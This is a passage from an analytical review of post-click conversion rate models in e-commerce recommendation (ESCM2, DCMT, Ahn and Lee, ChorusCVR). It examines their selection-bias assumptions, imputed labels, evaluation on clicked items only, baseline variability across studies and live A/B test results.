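Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *DCMT*, object that ESCM2's weighted loss uses only clicked items. Their model gives the purchase network a second output, v*, for the probability that the customer would not buy. Its purchase loss is

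L = (1/N) × [Σ over clicked items of ℓ(z, v) / p + Σ over unclicked items of ℓ(1, v*) / (1 − p)] + (0.001/N) × Σ |1 − (v + v*)|

The second sum trains the network to predict that no unclicked customer would have bought. The last term adds a mild penalty when v and v* do not sum to 1.

If v + v* were exactly 1, then ℓ(1, v*) would equal ℓ(0, v), the loss for labelling an unclicked item as not bought. Ma and colleagues rejected this simple remedy because the labels are wrong. In the 1,000 showings, the 40 clicked items would count as 1,000 with 50 purchases, and the 960 unclicked items would count as another 1,000 with no purchases. Training on this loss alone would give a predicted purchase rate of 50 / 2,000 = 2.5%, half the rate among clickers. The predicted rate would be halved for every kind of showing, so the ranking of items, and therefore the AUC, would not change.

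Zhu and colleagues admit that the second sum includes wrong labels and rely on the mild penalty to limit the damage. Their proof that the method is unbiased requires v + v* = 1 for every showing. It also requires the predicted click probability to be exactly 1 for every clicked item and 0 for every unclicked one, which means there is no overlap. The "true" loss in the proof counts every unclicked item as not bought.

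The same assumption affects their evidence from Alipay's search service, where a "conversion" is a second click on a service's detailed page. Among clicked results, 76% led to a conversion. Zhu and colleagues put the true rate over all results at 13.0%, counting every unclicked result as a failure, and judge models by how close their average prediction comes to it. DCMT's average was 34.3%, and the weighted ESCM2's was 67.6%. But 13.0% is the rate at which results are both clicked and converted, not the forced-click rate. DCMT's average would be the right forced-click rate if 26% of the unclicked results would have converted if clicked, and ESCM2's would be right if the share were 66%. The data cannot show which average is closer to the forced-click rate. DCMT's average is also almost exactly half of ESCM2's, as the halving above would produce, though that may be a coincidence.

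On five public datasets, DCMT's AUC on clicked items was on average 1.07% higher in relative terms than the best competing model's, with gains from 0.10% to 2.56%.

### Guessing the missing labels

More recent models estimate which non-clickers would have bought. Ahn and Lee train a network on clicked items to predict purchases from the recorded features and a hidden factor that stands for whatever else leads a customer to buy. They then apply it to the unclicked items and label them in one of two ways. The stricter method labels an unclicked item as bought only if its predicted purchase rate is at least as high as the highest for any clicked item. The other labels enough unclicked items as bought to match the purchase rate among clicked items, which contradicts ESCM2's assumption that clickers buy more. The estimated labels get a very small weight, 0.0001, in the training loss.

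Ahn and Lee accurately describe this as simulating one of many plausible answers. With an ordinary network on Ali-CCP, the stricter labels gave an AUC of 67.9 on clicked items, compared with 67.4 for DCMT and 66.9 for the weighted ESCM2. *ChorusCVR* (2025), from the video platform Kuaishou, also adds estimated labels for unclicked items. It beat its best rival by 0.9 points on Ali-CCP and by 0.1 points on Kuaishou's own data.

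### More data or less bias

If the gains come from extra training signal and not from removing bias, models that only share parameters should do about as well as entire-space models. O'Brien and colleagues found this in the Twitter comparison described earlier, where shared layers alone gained 1.3% and the full entire-space model gained 1.2%.

Only those two designs were better than separate networks at the 1% significance level, and the designs that used the click data did not differ significantly from one another. The reported standard errors are several times larger than the gains, so they must be in different units if the significance tests are right. O'Brien and colleagues take the 0.9% gain from entire-space training without sharing as a sign that selection bias matters, but that gain was not statistically significant. They conclude that developers can choose whichever design is easiest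 to add to their system.

Zhang and colleagues' results on 11.5 billion showings from Taobao point the other way. The table gives AUC multiplied by 100.

| Model | Shares embeddings | Weights clicks | Clicked items: purchase | All items: click and purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | No | No | 81.66 | 76.28 |
| Weighted | No | Yes | 82.13 | 76.45 |
| 2018 entire-space model | Yes | No | 82.17 | 76.55 |
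| Weighted, with sharing | Yes | Yes | 82.57 | 76.89 |
| Doubly robust, with sharing | Yes | Yes | 82.72 | 77.23 |

Here weighting and sharing each helped, and together they helped more. Weighting alone helped more on clicked items (0.47 points) than on all items (0.17 points), although it is meant to improve predictions on items people seldom click. The doubly robust model worked best when it trained on a sample only one and a half times the size of the clicked set, and did worse as the sample included more unclicked items. So scarcity of purchases is enough to explain the 2018 model's gain at Twitter. At Taobao the weights helped, but it is not clear that they did so by removing bias.

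### Testing the correction on clicked items

Ma, Wang, Zhu and Ahn, each with colleagues, all score the purchase prediction on the clicked items in their test data. *UKD* (2022) explains that only clicked adverts have labels for what happened after the click. These papers criticise training on clicked items but still test this prediction only on those items.

Testing only on clicked items is particularly unsuitable for judging weights. A weighted loss gives up some accuracy on commonly clicked items to gain it on rarely clicked ones, so if it works as intended, its score on this test should stay the same or fall. A higher score suggests some other benefit, such as better use of scarce data. The test can also fail to reveal wrong labels. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, a model that treated unclicked items as not bought scored 61.1 on Ali-CCP and 75.6 on Ant's data, slightly higher than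 the 2018 model's 60.7 and 75.5.

The same papers also report the AUC for click and purchase together on all items. Every showing has that label, so the test is unrestricted. It measures what a ranking system needs, but it gives no information about the forced-click rate.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. The table shows the AUC on clicked items in Ali-CCP for the 2018 model and for the best new model in each study.

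| Study | 2018 model | Study's new model |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 68.6 | |
| Wang and colleagues | 60.7 | 61.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 62.9 | 64.9 |
| Ahn and Lee | 64.7 | 67.9 |
| Dolin and colleagues | 69.5 | 70.6 |

The 2018 model's scores differ by almost nine points, far more than any new model's gain. Some of the difference comes from the features and the embedding size, which was 18 numbers per feature in Ma and colleagues' study and five in Wang's and Ahn's. On AliExpress data from the United States, the 2018 model scored 50.9, barely better than chance, in Zhu and colleagues' tests and 79.5 in Ahn and Lee's. When a baseline's scores vary this much, a large lead over it may mean only that the baseline was badly tuned.

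Some researchers have tried to get closer to an unrestricted test of purchase prediction. *UKD* weights each clicked test item by the inverse of its predicted click probability before calculating the AUC, which corrects for selection on features if the click predictions are accurate. *Enhanced Doubly Robust Learning for Debiasing Post-click Conversion Rate Estimation* (2021) and *A Generalized Doubly Robust Learning Framework for Debiasing Post-Click Conversion Rate Prediction* (2022) use test data in which people rated randomly chosen items, which is close to a forced click. But a rating is not a purchase, and both papers acknowledge that a shop cannot make its users click at random. Ahn and Lee tested on customers who had not clicked during training but did click in the test period. Their model scored 69.1, against 67.8 for DCMT, but this test also includes only people who clicked.

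Companies have also compared some of the models on live customers. The last column gives the change in conversions per visitor, page view or showing.

| Model | Compared with | Where | Days | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESCM2, weighted | 2018 model | Ant insurance | 6 | +3.92% |
| ESCM2, weighted | 2018 model | Ant insurance, redesigned | 6 | +1.75% |
| ESCM2, weighted | Shared-layer model | Alipay search | 7 | −0.22% |
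| ESCM2, doubly robust | Shared-layer model | Alipay search | 7 | −0.02% |
| DCMT | Shared-layer model | Alipay search | 7 | +0.75% |
| Ahn and Lee's model | ESCM2, weighted | Advertising platform | 5 | +5.60% |

ESCM2 beat the 2018 model at Ant's insurance service but did no better than a model with shared layers in Alipay's search. The search data included 88 million conversions for training, so scarcity was not a problem there. The insurance results were also noisy, with the number of orders in the first test changing by between −9.8% and +9.1% from day to day. Ahn and Lee report a 17.35% rise in purchases per click, but purchases per showing rose only 5.60%, so clicks per showing must have fallen by about 10%. Purchases per showing are the better guide to the model's value.

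A live test shows which system sells more, but not whether predictions for non-clickers are right, because the non-clickers still don't click. A shop could learn something about them by randomly varying how prominently it displays an item, much as the lender learned from assigning loan officers at random. Suppose 8% of customers click and 0.28% buy when an item is at the top of the page, and 4% click and 0.20% buy when it is lower down. If position affects purchases only through clicks, the additional four clicks per 100 customers lead to 0.08 purchases, a rate of 2%, compared with 5% for the customers who click even when the item is lower down. The shop still couldn't observe whether customers who click in neither position would buy if they did click.
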